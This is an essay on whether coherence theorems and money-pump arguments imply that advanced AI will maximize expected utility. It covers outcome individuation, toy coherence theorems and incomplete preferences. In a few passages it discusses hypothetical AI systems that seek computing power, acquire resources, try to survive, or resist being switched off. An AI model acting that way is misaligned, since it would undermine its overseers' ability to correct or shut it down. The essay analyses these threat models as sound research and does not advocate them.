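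Ngo later lost confidence in his original definitions of coherence, though not in the main argument, and published a revised version that raises two more difficulties. First, an agent that regards all states as equally good can do anything without choosing against its preferences. Second, we don't know what an agent believes. A robot that wants to make paperclips but is certain that standing still would destroy them all may twitch forever, and a limited record of its behaviour could not show that its preferences are incoherent. We could require reasonable beliefs, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

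A prediction with real content would therefore be that advanced AI systems will look coherent if we sort outcomes by the features people consider important, and if the systems have reasonable beliefs and are not indifferent too often. Ngo argues that the theorems don't support this qualified prediction, because they don't define which features are important or which beliefs are reasonable. He would stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk directly about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment. Others have tried to specify which differences between outcomes should count.

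### What an agent would have done

A reviewer of Shah's essay objected that the construction works less well when we specify a system's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations that never arise. The reviewer added that we can often do this in practice.

Knowing an agent's whole policy is not enough to show that it fails to maximize expected utility. The utility function fitted to the twitching robot already covers what it would do after every sequence of colours, including those that never appear. But if we also knew which histories the robot preferred, including those its policy could never produce, we might find preferences that expected utility theory rules out. Suppose it prefers TTT to SSS, SSS to TST, and TST to TTT. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function over the eight histories represents them.

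Learning those preferences from behaviour is harder. Yudkowsky's player makes two choices between chances of $1 million and $5 million that fit no utility function over amounts of money. But if outcomes are histories that include the offers, winning $1 million after the first offer is a different outcome from winning it after the second. We can then assign utility 1 to every history in which the player makes their usual choices and 0 to the rest, and both choices fit this utility function. So counterfactual choices restrict behaviour only if we also limit what counts as an outcome.

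Shah accepted that maximizing expected utility is not an empty requirement if we know an agent's counterfactual behaviour. He said he might then retitle his essay "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk", but that its content would be effectively the same. The argument he was criticizing assumes only that an AI system is intelligent, which does not tell us what the system would do in each possible situation.

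The reviewer also argued that the theorems can be informative about real systems, which have limited resources. Even an *E. coli* bacterium has to use its energy efficiently when it swims in search of food, and we could test whether it does. Shah agreed, so long as we know what counts as resources and can assume that the system has no preferences about how it uses them. These assumptions are easy to make for a bacterium, but for an advanced AI system that nobody has built yet, they are much of what the coherence argument was supposed to establish.

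### Kosoy's review

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, accepted Shah's proof but thought it did not refute Yudkowsky's claim, which she read as covering only agents that already have goals. The twitching robot is not a counterexample to that narrower claim. Shah replied to such criticisms that many readers had taken the stronger claim from Yudkowsky's work, whether or not Yudkowsky intended it, and that it needed correcting.

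Shah had suggested trying to build AI systems that are not goal-directed, which might avoid many of the expected dangers. Kosoy doubted that we could do without goal-directed systems, because defending people against somebody else's dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term plans in the physical world, and she considers the ability to make such plans goal-directed almost by definition. She concluded that von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions are too weak for studying goal-directed agents, and that researchers should look for better ones.

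Shah answered that he no longer held the view she was criticizing, if he ever had, but he still thought that a system could plan without seeking power. Google Maps, for example, finds good routes without trying to acquire more computers. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works entirely within a model that people gave it. A generally intelligent system would have to build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently sophisticated model would include the fact that resources are useful for achieving almost anything. Her reply still has to assume that the system will use what it knows to bring about particular outcomes, as Shah's example of an intelligent agent whose knowledge never affects its actions shows.

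## Can the argument be restored by limiting what counts as an outcome?

A money pump works only if the agent ends up with the same thing it started with, minus the payment. In the pump with the fee up front, Alex pays a dollar to keep a P, because declining would lead to a Q. But suppose Alex hates being exploited. Paying now leads to "a P with $99, when I could have kept the P and all $100". Alex may like this less than the Q, while still preferring an ordinary P with $99 to the Q. Alex then declines the first offer, takes the Q at the second, and pays nothing, even though the preferences among the three computers are still circular.

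Gustafsson rejects letting people describe outcomes as finely as they like. He argues that any series of choices would then be compatible with the axioms, because every apparent violation would disappear under some finer description. Shah's utility functions over whole histories have the same effect. A money-pump argument therefore needs a rule for when two outcomes count as the same.

### Maurice's holidays

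Philosophers had been looking for such a rule since at least 1991, when John Broome described a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, even though his reasons make sense. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) reviews the debate that followed.

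Broome removes the loop in Maurice's preferences by splitting staying at home into two outcomes. Maurice prefers staying home without cowardice to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home as a coward.

Unfortunately, the same remedy can make anyone's preferences transitive. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about his returns but picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat, because of how he happens to feel about each pairing. If we count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive too.

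Independence can be preserved just as easily. Yudkowsky's player violates it by favouring the $1 million only when it is certain. But if winning nothing after turning down a certain million counts as a worse outcome than winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have failed anyway, the player's choices no longer violate independence. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, found that decision theorists had worried about such redescriptions for decades. In 1968 Howard Raiffa complained that under such a description "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without limits on redescription the theory becomes empty, both as an account of what people do and as a standard for what they should do.

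Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in cowardice presumably meets this test, while a difference in the name of the other car maker does not. This rule goes beyond consistency because it requires judging what is worth caring about. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome used the problem against the view, derived from David Hume, that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. He argued that anyone who holds this view must either accept that some single preferences are irrational or allow any pattern of choices.

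James Dreier tried to defend the Humean view in 1996. He warned that finding a description under which someone's choices are consistent does not make them rational, because the person may not care about the difference the description relies on. His test uses comparisons that nobody could face as a choice. Maurice's preferences really form a chain if he would prefer home to mountaineering with the cowardice taken away, and are circular otherwise. Filipović objects that Herb can pass this test too, since he may well like Fiat-next-to-Renault better than Volkswagen.

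Filipović concludes that every rule limiting what counts as an outcome faces a dilemma. If the agent's own interests determine which differences between outcomes count, almost any pattern of choices is consistent. If something else determines this, the theory needs a separate account of what agents ought to care about, which the axioms don't supply.

Maurice can also still lose money when outcomes are finely described. He would pay a little to swap mountaineering for Rome, and a little more to swap Rome for home. The trader then offers him mountaineering again. Staying home would now be cowardly, so he pays to go mountaineering. Broome thought this was unfair, as if someone had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader knew nothing that Maurice didn't, so this loss should count if money pumps are meant to show the practical harm of bad preferences.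 He thinks money pumps work only on coarsely described goods that can be traded, and that Maurice's sensible preferences among such goods are a counterexample to transitivity.

### Gustafsson's principle

Gustafsson accepts that the theory needs an account of what agents may care about. Under his *Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference*, two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

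He applies it to a variant of Maurice's case. Suppose Maurice also prefers mountaineering to "home when the only alternative is Rome". This completes a cycle, but no trader can exploit it, because offering him mountaineering would mean Rome was no longer the only alternative. Gustafsson answers that Maurice may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about the list of alternatives as such. So "home when the only alternative is Rome" is the same outcome as "home without being a coward". Maurice could face a choice between that outcome and mountaineering, for example on a day when nobody would think it cowardly to decline. If he would still go mountaineering, his preferences are circular and a trader can exploit them. If he would stay at home, he has the harmless chain that Broome described.

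The principle may not sort outcomes consistently. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. If rationality requires indifference whenever we can't tell two things apart, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one is not the same as three. Gustafsson replies that the person can tell one lump from two indirectly, because three lumps taste different from one but not from two.

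The principle stops Alex's escape only if it is irrational to care about being fleeced, and Gustafsson argues that it is. In the ordinary pump with three trades, Alex has already lost the chance to keep the original computer and all the money before the last offer arrives. That chance is a sunk cost, and Gustafsson sees no reason for it to affect the choice between the remaining options. When the fee comes first, nothing has been lost yet. But Alex can predict that declining will not lead to keeping the original computer, given Alex's other preferences, so Gustafsson thinks Alex should already regard the chance to keep it for free as lost. He argues similarly against wanting to stick to a plan for its own sake, because having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it. He acknowledges that these limits on what an agent may prefer depart from a purely formal decision theory.

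The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a response to Gustafsson, objects that the options in a pump have to match what the agent values, and that the agent may interpret a series of trades as worthwhile overall. A trader who could also control how the agent interprets the trades could exploit anyone.

### From a norm to a prediction

Even if Gustafsson is right about what it is rational to care about, a trained system may care about something else. Suppose an AI assistant prefers finishing the plan it has announced to switching halfway to a slightly better one, even if nobody else would ever know. This preference is irrational by Gustafsson's standards, but the assistant loses nothing by its own standards when it acts on it.

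This matters for Omohundro's version of the argument, in which a self-improving system repairs its vulnerabilities. An assistant that values keeping to its plans gets something it values for the resources it spends on them, so it has no vulnerability to repair. Its developers might train the preference away because it costs them money, but that claim about training needs its own evidence.

Money-pump arguments must also meet different conditions to support a norm than to support a prediction. Gustafsson says it is irrelevant to the norm whether anyone is likely to meet a trader who would exploit them, because preferences that would force a loss in some possible situation are irrational everywhere. A prediction requires some actual pressure on the system, and for people that pressure seems weak. Filipović cites a 2016 review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, who examined more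 than 100 studies of people violating the axioms and found no evidence that anyone had been money-pumped as a result. AI systems might face more persistent opponents, but we can't infer that from the money pumps themselves.

For predicting behaviour, it would make more sense to count outcomes as different whenever the agent actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best rule philosophers have proposed, but they point out that it is hard to find out which differences a person cares about, even when we can ask. And if an AI system turns out to care about how it reached an outcome, this rule adds the route to the description of the outcome, and the money pump no longer works.

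### A theorem about final states

Another approach is to stipulate that only the final state of the world has value, rather than ask what agents should care about. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell did this in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, published in August 2024. Their setting is a deterministic Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state at each time step. The agent has no memory, so its policy can depend only on the time and the current state.

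If every final state is equally good, every policy is optimal. The theorem is that some policies are optimal *only* in this trivial case. Wentworth and Lorell's example is an agent that could move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. Staying in the first state is optimal only if no other state is better, and the same is true of every other state, so all the states must be equally good.

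To see how the proof works over several steps, consider a courier robot that starts at the north or south depot and makes two moves. The first takes it to the bridge, the tunnel or the ferry, and the second to its final stop at the harbour, the market or the station. Let h, m and s be the values of ending at those stops.

| Robot is at | Can go to | Goes to | Optimal only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | harbour or market | harbour | h ≥ m |
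| Tunnel | market or station | market | m ≥ s |
| Ferry | market or station | station | s ≥ m |
| North depot | bridge, tunnel or ferry | bridge | h ≥ m and h ≥ s |
| South depot | bridge, tunnel or ferry | tunnel | m ≥ h and m ≥ s |

The proof works backward from the end. The value of being in a state is the value of the best state reachable from it in the next step:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), over all S′ reachable from S.

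If the robot's last moves are optimal, the bridge is worth h, the tunnel m and the ferry s. These values give the conditions for the two depots. The robot goes from the tunnel to the market but from the ferry to the station, though it could have gone to either stop each time, so m = s. It goes from one depot to the bridge and from the other to the tunnel, so h = m. The policy is therefore consistent only with the trivial values, which make all three stops equally good.

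Suppose instead that the robot goes from the ferry to the market. The two depots still require h = m, but s can now differ. The values h = 1, m = 1 and s = 0 fit the whole policy, so we can describe the robot as trying to reach the harbour or the market and avoid the station. In general, a policy fits only the trivial values exactly when conflicting choices like these link all the final states. Wentworth and Lorell add that the result extends to approximately optimal agents, except that the values must be nearly equal instead of exactly equal.

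This is a real restriction on behaviour, of the kind Shah's construction seemed to rule out, but it depends on giving no value to anything before the end. Wentworth and Lorell stress that if the robot could also earn rewards along the way, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever the robot does. For them, coherence was always about utility over something specific, and it restricts behaviour when an agent acts now for the sake of something much later. They compare this to electric fields, where any field is possible with the right arrangement of charges, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges.

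The theorem also requires different routes to lead to the same final state. Suppose the robot keeps a log of its moves, and the log is part of the state. Then arriving at the market by tunnel and arriving by ferry are different final states. No two states lead to the same next state, so conflicting choices can't arise. Any policy is then optimal for a function that subtracts a point for each logged move that departs from that policy. This is the difficulty Ngo raised with the traveller who remembers the trip. Real AI systems leave records of what they do, so to apply the theorem we would have to assume that the system doesn't care about those records.

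The theorem also leaves out uncertainty, which Wentworth and Lorell consider its most important simplification. The proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in. A fuller theorem would derive both the agent's probabilities and its values from its behaviour. Here the numbers only rank final states, so the theorem does not show that anything maximizes *expected* utility.

Wentworth and Lorell's proof involves no trader or money pump, which they consider an advantage. But this also means the proof doesn't show that the robot in the table loses anything. The robot would lose if it had a complete ranking of the stops and cared about where it ended up. The agent that scores options on two measures can choose A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A without choosing against its preferences. Those choices are optimal only if all three options are equally good, so the theorem can't distinguish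 this agent from one that doesn't care which of the three it gets. Wentworth and Lorell say that coherence is about the preferences an agent's choices reveal, and this agent's choices reveal no ranking.

A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* accepted that a utility maximizer of this restricted kind might well be frightening, but asked what shows that a superintelligence would be one. The theorem can't show this because it assumes the restriction.

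### Simple utility functions

One could limit how complicated a utility function may be, instead of what it may be about. Fernandez counts a system as goal-directed if the shortest computer program that predicts its behavior does so by treating it as an expected-utility maximizer. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is enough. Another program could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the movement that scores highest on the robot's fitted utility function, but it would be much longer and no more accurate. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount.

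Under his looser test, it is enough that this is your own best way of predicting the system. Most of us predict a chess program by asking what a good player would do, although we could in principle work through its code by hand. Shah replied that an argument based on this test proves too much, since many people without technical training best understand their laptops as pursuing goals and needn't fear that the laptops will take over the world. The shortest-program version avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on what the observer knows.

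Another commenter pointed out a practical problem with it, though. To find out whether the shortest program treats a new AI system as a maximizer, we would have to work out how the system behaves in a great many situations. By then we could probably check directly whether it would deceive us. Fernandez expected that most systems more intelligent than people would pass his test, and that most systems that pass it would seek computing power and try to survive. He left the argument for the first claim to another post. Shah was content with this approach because Fernandez had based his argument on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization, as Shah had wanted people to do when arguing about AI risk.

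### Preferences over actions

Competition would support the missing premise, that agents care only about results, if such agents outperformed all others, because we should then expect to see them. But caring about its own actions need not make an agent any less capable. Suppose one trading program maximizes profit, and a second maximizes a utility that is 1 when it makes the trade the first would have made in the same situation, and 0 otherwise. The second program makes exactly as much money as the first, although its utility function assigns no value to money. The same construction works for any task, so high performance alone can't show that an agent cares only about results.

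This copy is no safer than the original, because it would resist being switched off whenever the original would. Preferences over actions become useful when they include limits. A third program could copy the first program's legal trades and make no others. It would lose only the profits from illegal trades. Chess programs already work within such limits. They choose only among legal moves and never try to tamper with the opponent's computer, yet they play far better than any person.

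Such limits have drawbacks. A trading firm can measure its profits every day, but it may take years to learn that a trade was illegal, so training a program to respect the law is harder than training it to make money. Copying also requires a capable program to copy, and that program may itself be dangerous. Developers might therefore build systems that pursue only results because these are easier to train, but no coherence theorem implies that they will.

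Limiting what counts as an outcome can restore the coherence argument, but only with an added premise about what the agent values. Gustafsson's money pumps require an agent that does not care how it got what it has. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires one that cares only about a later state of the world, and Fernandez's test requires one whose behaviour is easiest to explain by its goals. Some advanced AI systems may well fit these descriptions, but showing that they avoid dominated strategies would not establish this, because which strategies are dominated depends on what the agent values.

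## What remains of utility theory when completeness is dropped?

Even with a fixed list of outcomes, the coherence argument needs completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two lotteries. Economists doubted this axiom long before anyone applied it to AI. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate idealization, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Robert Aumann made the first systematic attempt to do without it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962).

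Aumann thought all the axioms misdescribe real people, but he found only completeness hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. Some choices are too complex to judge, and others will never come up. In his example, someone prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea. If the chances are reversed, the same person prefers the lottery. Completeness requires the person to have a preference or be indifferent between cocoa and every lottery in between, and Aumann doubted that a rational person must.

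### Law or the clarinet

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang popularized another argument against completeness, called the *small-improvement argument*. Raz described a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose she prefers neither career to the other, and the law firm then offers her another $1,000 a year. She prefers the better-paid law career to the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to the clarinet. If she had been indifferent between the two careers, the raise would have broken the tie, like Kay's extra day at the beach, so she must have a preferential gap between them.

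This reasoning assumes that if she strictly prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, she strictly prefers X to Z. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) show in *Small amendment arguments* that the argument is valid only with this assumption. Without it, she could be indifferent between the clarinet and each of the law careers while preferring the better-paid one. Her preferences would then be complete but not transitive, like those of the coffee drinker who can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three.

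Slightly worsening an option, or changing it without making it better or worse, can serve the same purpose as improving it. Van Hees and colleagues imagine a music lover who ranks neither Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009 nor a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* above the other. She enjoyed Dylan's second concert exactly as much as his first, yet she prefers the second concert to the opera. If her indifference is transitive, she cannot be indifferent between the first concert and the opera, so she must have a gap between them.

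They also argue that complete preferences would be more troubling than incomplete ones. Suppose the would-be lawyer is indifferent between the clarinet and each law career. She could swap the better-paid law career for the clarinet, and the clarinet for the worse-paid law career, each time getting something she finds at least as good as what she gave up. She would end up with a career she likes strictly less than her first. If she has gaps in her preferences instead of these indifferences, her weak preferences don't form such a loop. But this comparison covers only swaps for something at least as good, so it leaves open what happens to an agent willing to swap across a gap, as in the trades from A to B to A-.

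Some philosophers accept Raz's case but deny that the person's preferences are incomplete. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson distinguishes incomplete preferences from complete preferences that are indeterminate. If her preferences are indeterminate, she does rank the careers, but there is no fact about which of several rankings is hers. Gustafsson argues that the standard money-pump argument for transitivity works if preferences are complete but indeterminate, and fails if they may be incomplete. Alternatively, she may have a definite ranking without knowing what it is, and more experience of law and music might reveal it.

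We can't easily tell these possibilities apart by asking people about their careers. But the coherence argument is meant to cover any advanced AI system, and someone could build one that scores options on two measures, with no rate of exchange between them and so no hidden ranking to discover.

### A set of utility functions

Much of expected utility theory survives without completeness. The main result is the *multi-utility theorem*, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) give a version for finitely many outcomes in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, and also credit the economists Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells. It requires that the agent finds every lottery at least as good as itself, that its preferences are transitive, and that they satisfy the following versions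 of independence and continuity for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- *Independence*: X ≿ Y exactly when XpZ ≿ YpZ, for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if XpY ≻ Z for every p above 0, however small, then Y ≿ Z.

Preferences meet these requirements if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for every X and Y,

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o) for every u in U.

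The agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility. It strictly prefers X if, in addition, at least one function gives X a higher expected utility. It has a gap between them if one function gives X a higher expected utility and another gives Y a higher one. Its preferences are complete exactly when a single function can represent them.

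Aumann's cocoa drinker fits this description. Every function in the set assigns coffee a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1, and the set contains one function for each possible utility of cocoa between 0.4 and 0.6. A lottery with a 25% chance of tea and a 75% chance of coffee has an expected utility of 0.25, which is lower than cocoa's utility in every function. If the chance of tea is 75%, the lottery's expected utility is higher than cocoa's in every function. If the chance is 50%, it is higher in some functions and lower in others, so the drinker has a gap.

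For the agent with two measures, the set contains the two measures and every weighted average of them. The table shows the two measures and their equally weighted average. It also adds two options: an even chance of A or B, and a new option C that is mediocre on both measures.

| Option | First measure | Second measure | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
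| A- | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Even chance of A or B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

For A+, A, A- and B, the theorem gives the same strict preferences and gaps as before. The agent also has gaps between the even chance and each of A and B. But every function ranks the even chance above C, so the agent strictly prefers it to C. We need to check only the two measures, because whenever both rank one option above another, so does every weighted average of them.

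With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem needs stronger conditions. Dubra and colleagues proved it for outcomes that form a compact metric space, such as all amounts of money from $0 to $100. McCarthy and colleagues showed that in some larger settings, preferences can satisfy independence and the continuity condition above even though no set of utility functions represents them.

Aumann's own result used a single function and held in only one direction. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then u(X) > u(Y), but u(X) can also be higher when the agent has a gap. The equal-weights column is a function of this kind. It correctly puts A+ above A and A above A-, but it also puts B above A-, where the agent has no preference. Giving the first measure nine-tenths of the weight works just as well, and that function puts A- far above B, at 2.6 against 1.2. So we can't recover the agent's preferences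 from one such function, because it doesn't tell us which differences in utility correspond to preferences and which fall across gaps. The full set does tell us. (One of the 1962 theorems was also false as stated. In a 1964 correction, Aumann showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as the two measures do here.)

### Choosing across a gap

The multi-utility theorem describes what an agent prefers, but not what it will do when it has to choose between A and B. An expected utility maximizer picks an *optimal* option, one it finds at least as good as every alternative. If the options are A, A- and B, the agent with two measures has no optimal option, because it finds neither A nor B at least as good as the other.

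A weaker rule is *maximality*, which allows the agent to choose any option unless it strictly prefers another available one. When A, A- and B are all available, the agent may choose A or B, but not A-, because it prefers A. If only A- and B are available, it may choose either. The rule therefore prevents the agent from choosing a dominated option in a single decision. It may not be enough in a series of decisions, since A may no longer be available when the agent chooses between A- and B.

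Maximality allows more choices than following some utility function in the set. If the options are A, B and C, the agent may choose C, because it prefers neither A nor B to C. But no function in the set ranks C first, since A and B both beat it with equal weights, and any other weights favour A or B even more. C is like the stallholder's newspapers, which lost to a coin toss between umbrellas and ice cream when they scored 1 in either weather. If the agent can also toss a coin between A and B, it prefers the toss to C, so maximality no longer allows C.

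### When the coin is in the air

Risk makes it harder to say what an agent with gaps should prefer. The philosopher Caspar Hare posed the problem in *Take the sugar* (2010), with a kind of case now known as *opaque sweetening*. Let B+ be a sweetening of B that scores 1.2 and 3.2. A fair coin decides what the agent gets from each of two gambles:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
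| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

The sweetened gamble offers the same chances of better versions of the same things, which seems a good reason to prefer it. *Stochastic dominance* makes this precise by requiring an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely to give something the agent finds at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. But the agent gets B+ instead of A if the coin lands heads, and A+ instead of B if it lands tails, and it has a gap between the two in each case. So it knows in advance that it will not prefer what the sweetened gamble gives it, however the coin lands. Under a principle called *statewise maximality*, it therefore need not prefer the sweetened gamble.

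In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend stochastic dominance. They doubt that preference gaps are rational, but assume for the argument that they are. They first consider whether an agent may always adopt the attitudes it knows it would have with full information. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed. One gamble pays A+ on heads and A on tails, and another pays A on heads and A+ on tails. After the toss, the agent will certainly prefer one gamble's result to the other's. Before the toss, it should still be indifferent between the gambles. So knowing that it will have an attitude later is not always a reason to have it now.

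One could instead argue that only final outcomes matter, and that a result of the coin toss should count in favor of neither gamble if the agent has no preference between the outcomes the gambles would give on that result. Francis and Gustafsson show that this view leads to a cycle. In the next table, each column has a one-in-three chance.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
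| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 gives a better outcome than G2 in the first state, and there are gaps between their outcomes in the other two. If the agent ignores states with gaps, it must prefer G1 to G2. By the same reasoning, it must prefer G2 to G3 because of the second state, and G3 to G1 because of the third.

Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument starts with outcomes that are easy to compare. If a gamble gives an apple on one side of a coin and poison on the other, it shouldn't matter which side gives the apple. The same goes for an orange and poison. They prove that it then shouldn't matter which side gives the apple and which the orange, even if the agent has a gap between the two fruits. The proof needs transitivity and the *sure-thing principle*, which lets an agent ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. In opaque sweetening,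 this result implies that the agent should be indifferent between the plain gamble and a reversed one that gives B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than the reversed one on both sides of the coin, so the agent should also prefer it to the plain one.

A critic could object that the premise about apples and poison is too close to the conclusion. Defenders of the premise reply that rejecting it would mean giving up almost all reasoning about probabilities, even where there are no gaps in preferences. The multi-utility theorem leads to the same conclusion. On both measures, the plain gamble averages 2 and the sweetened one averages 2.2, so every function in the set assigns the sweetened gamble a higher expected utility.

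The agent's preference for an even chance of A or B over C is more controversial, because the agent will end up with A or B and prefers neither to C. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Harvey Lederman proposes *negative dominance*, a principle that rules out such preferences. It allows an agent to prefer one lottery to another only if the agent prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman proves that this principle conflicts with independence, given a rich enough range of gaps, and he develops a consistent theory that keeps negative dominance and gives up independence. The theory also keeps stochastic dominance, so the dispute over C is separate from the one over opaque sweetening.

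Francis and Gustafsson answer with a choice between two job contracts. One pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The other gives an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation in proportion to their amounts would presumably prefer the first contract, even if they would not prefer it to a guarantee of either of the other two packages. Its being better on average in both respects seems a good enough reason. The same reasoning supports preferring the lottery to C, so independence looks like the better principle to keep, at least for an agent that values its two measures this way.

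In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a similar conflict to argue against incomparability in value. They combine a weak version of negative dominance with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Given some background assumptions, the two principles are incompatible if some outcomes are incomparable in value. Anyone who finds both principles compelling therefore has a reason, independent of money pumps, to reject incomparability. But the person who prefers the first contract has already rejected negative dominance.

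### A committee whose members hold vetoes

Wentworth's 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* brought a version of this mathematics into the AI debate. It describes an agent that prefers a pizza with pepperoni, mushrooms or both to a plain one, and prefers both toppings to either alone. The agent has no preference between pepperoni and mushrooms, and keeps whichever it already has. No single utility function represents this behaviour, but a committee of two can produce it. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a trade. The first vetoes swapping pepperoni for mushrooms, and the second vetoes swapping back.

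Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. Each member has one utility function, and the committee prefers X to Y when X has higher utility for every member. His result left out chance, and he called extending it to uncertainty an open problem. If we treat each function in the set as a member, the multi-utility theorem covers the case where the probabilities are known. The decision theorist Robert Nau had already allowed for incomplete beliefs too in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), where members can disagree about probabilities as well as utilities.

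Wentworth's main example was a financial market in which each trader maximizes their own utility. Nobody can exploit the market as a whole, but it has no utility function because its behaviour depends on how past trades have distributed wealth among the traders. Wentworth concluded that a committee is often a better model of an agent than a single maximizer, a view he and Lorell revised in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

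An agent can behave like a committee without containing any members, just as it can maximize expected utility without containing anything that corresponds to u. A real committee also need not give every member a veto. Danan and colleagues prove that if a group respects its members' unanimous preferences, then under mild technical conditions each of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum of the members' functions, with no negative weights. When the members have complete preferences, each has a veto if the group allows every such set of weights, but the group's preferences are also complete if it uses only one set.

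Wentworth's committee also keeps what it has whenever it faces a gap, a rule that is not part of the multi-utility theorem. Under this rule, an agent that owns A refuses B, so it can't go on to swap B for A-. The rule doesn't determine whether an agent with a plain pizza accepts pepperoni or mushrooms when both are on offer, since neither member would veto either trade.

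## Can an agent be exploited because its preferences are incomplete?

An agent with preferential gaps can lose something over a series of decisions even if it never takes an option when it strictly prefers another available one. The simplest example has two choice points, or *nodes*. Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump and credits it to Ruth Chang, who described it in 1997. The version below uses the agent that scores its options on two measures.

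| Node | One option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep A (3, 1) | go on to node 2 |
| 2 | take A- (2.8, 0.8) | take B (1, 3) |

These are the two trades described earlier, A for B and then B for A-. The agent knows about both offers from the start.

At node 2 the agent has a gap between A- and B, so it can take either without choosing against its preferences. At node 1, therefore, it can't predict from its preferences which it will take. It might end up with B, and since it doesn't prefer A to B, going on seems acceptable. But if it goes on and then takes A-, it has paid for something it could have kept for free. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each node would keep A half the time, get B a quarter of the time and end up with A- a quarter of the time.

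The agent that adds its two scores does not face this danger. It may also go on at node 1, but it always takes B at node 2.

This pump is non-forcing because the agent may take B at node 2, and then the trader has only swapped B for A. Gustafsson therefore finds it an implausible way to exploit anyone. He adds that an agent might block it with an extra rule for choosing across gaps, as long as the rule doesn't conflict with its preferences. To defend completeness, he instead argues from Chang's example that an agent with gaps must choose cautiously, and then constructs another pump that exploits agents because they are cautious.

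### Which choice is the mistake?

Gustafsson starts from what he calls the *Principle of Unexploitability*. Suppose an agent knows the whole series of offers, could keep X by refusing them all, and strictly prefers X to a souring of X. It is then irrational for the agent to carry out a plan that gives it that souring. An agent that swaps A for B and then B for A- violates this principle.

So the two swaps together are irrational. It is less clear that either swap is irrational by itself, but Gustafsson thinks one of them must be, provided there is nothing wrong with the agent's beliefs and preferences. This is his *Principle of Rational Decomposition*. An agent can only make the choice it currently faces. If a pair of choices were irrational but neither choice was, the agent would not have done anything wrong at any particular moment, and it could never use the ban on the pair to decide what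 to do.

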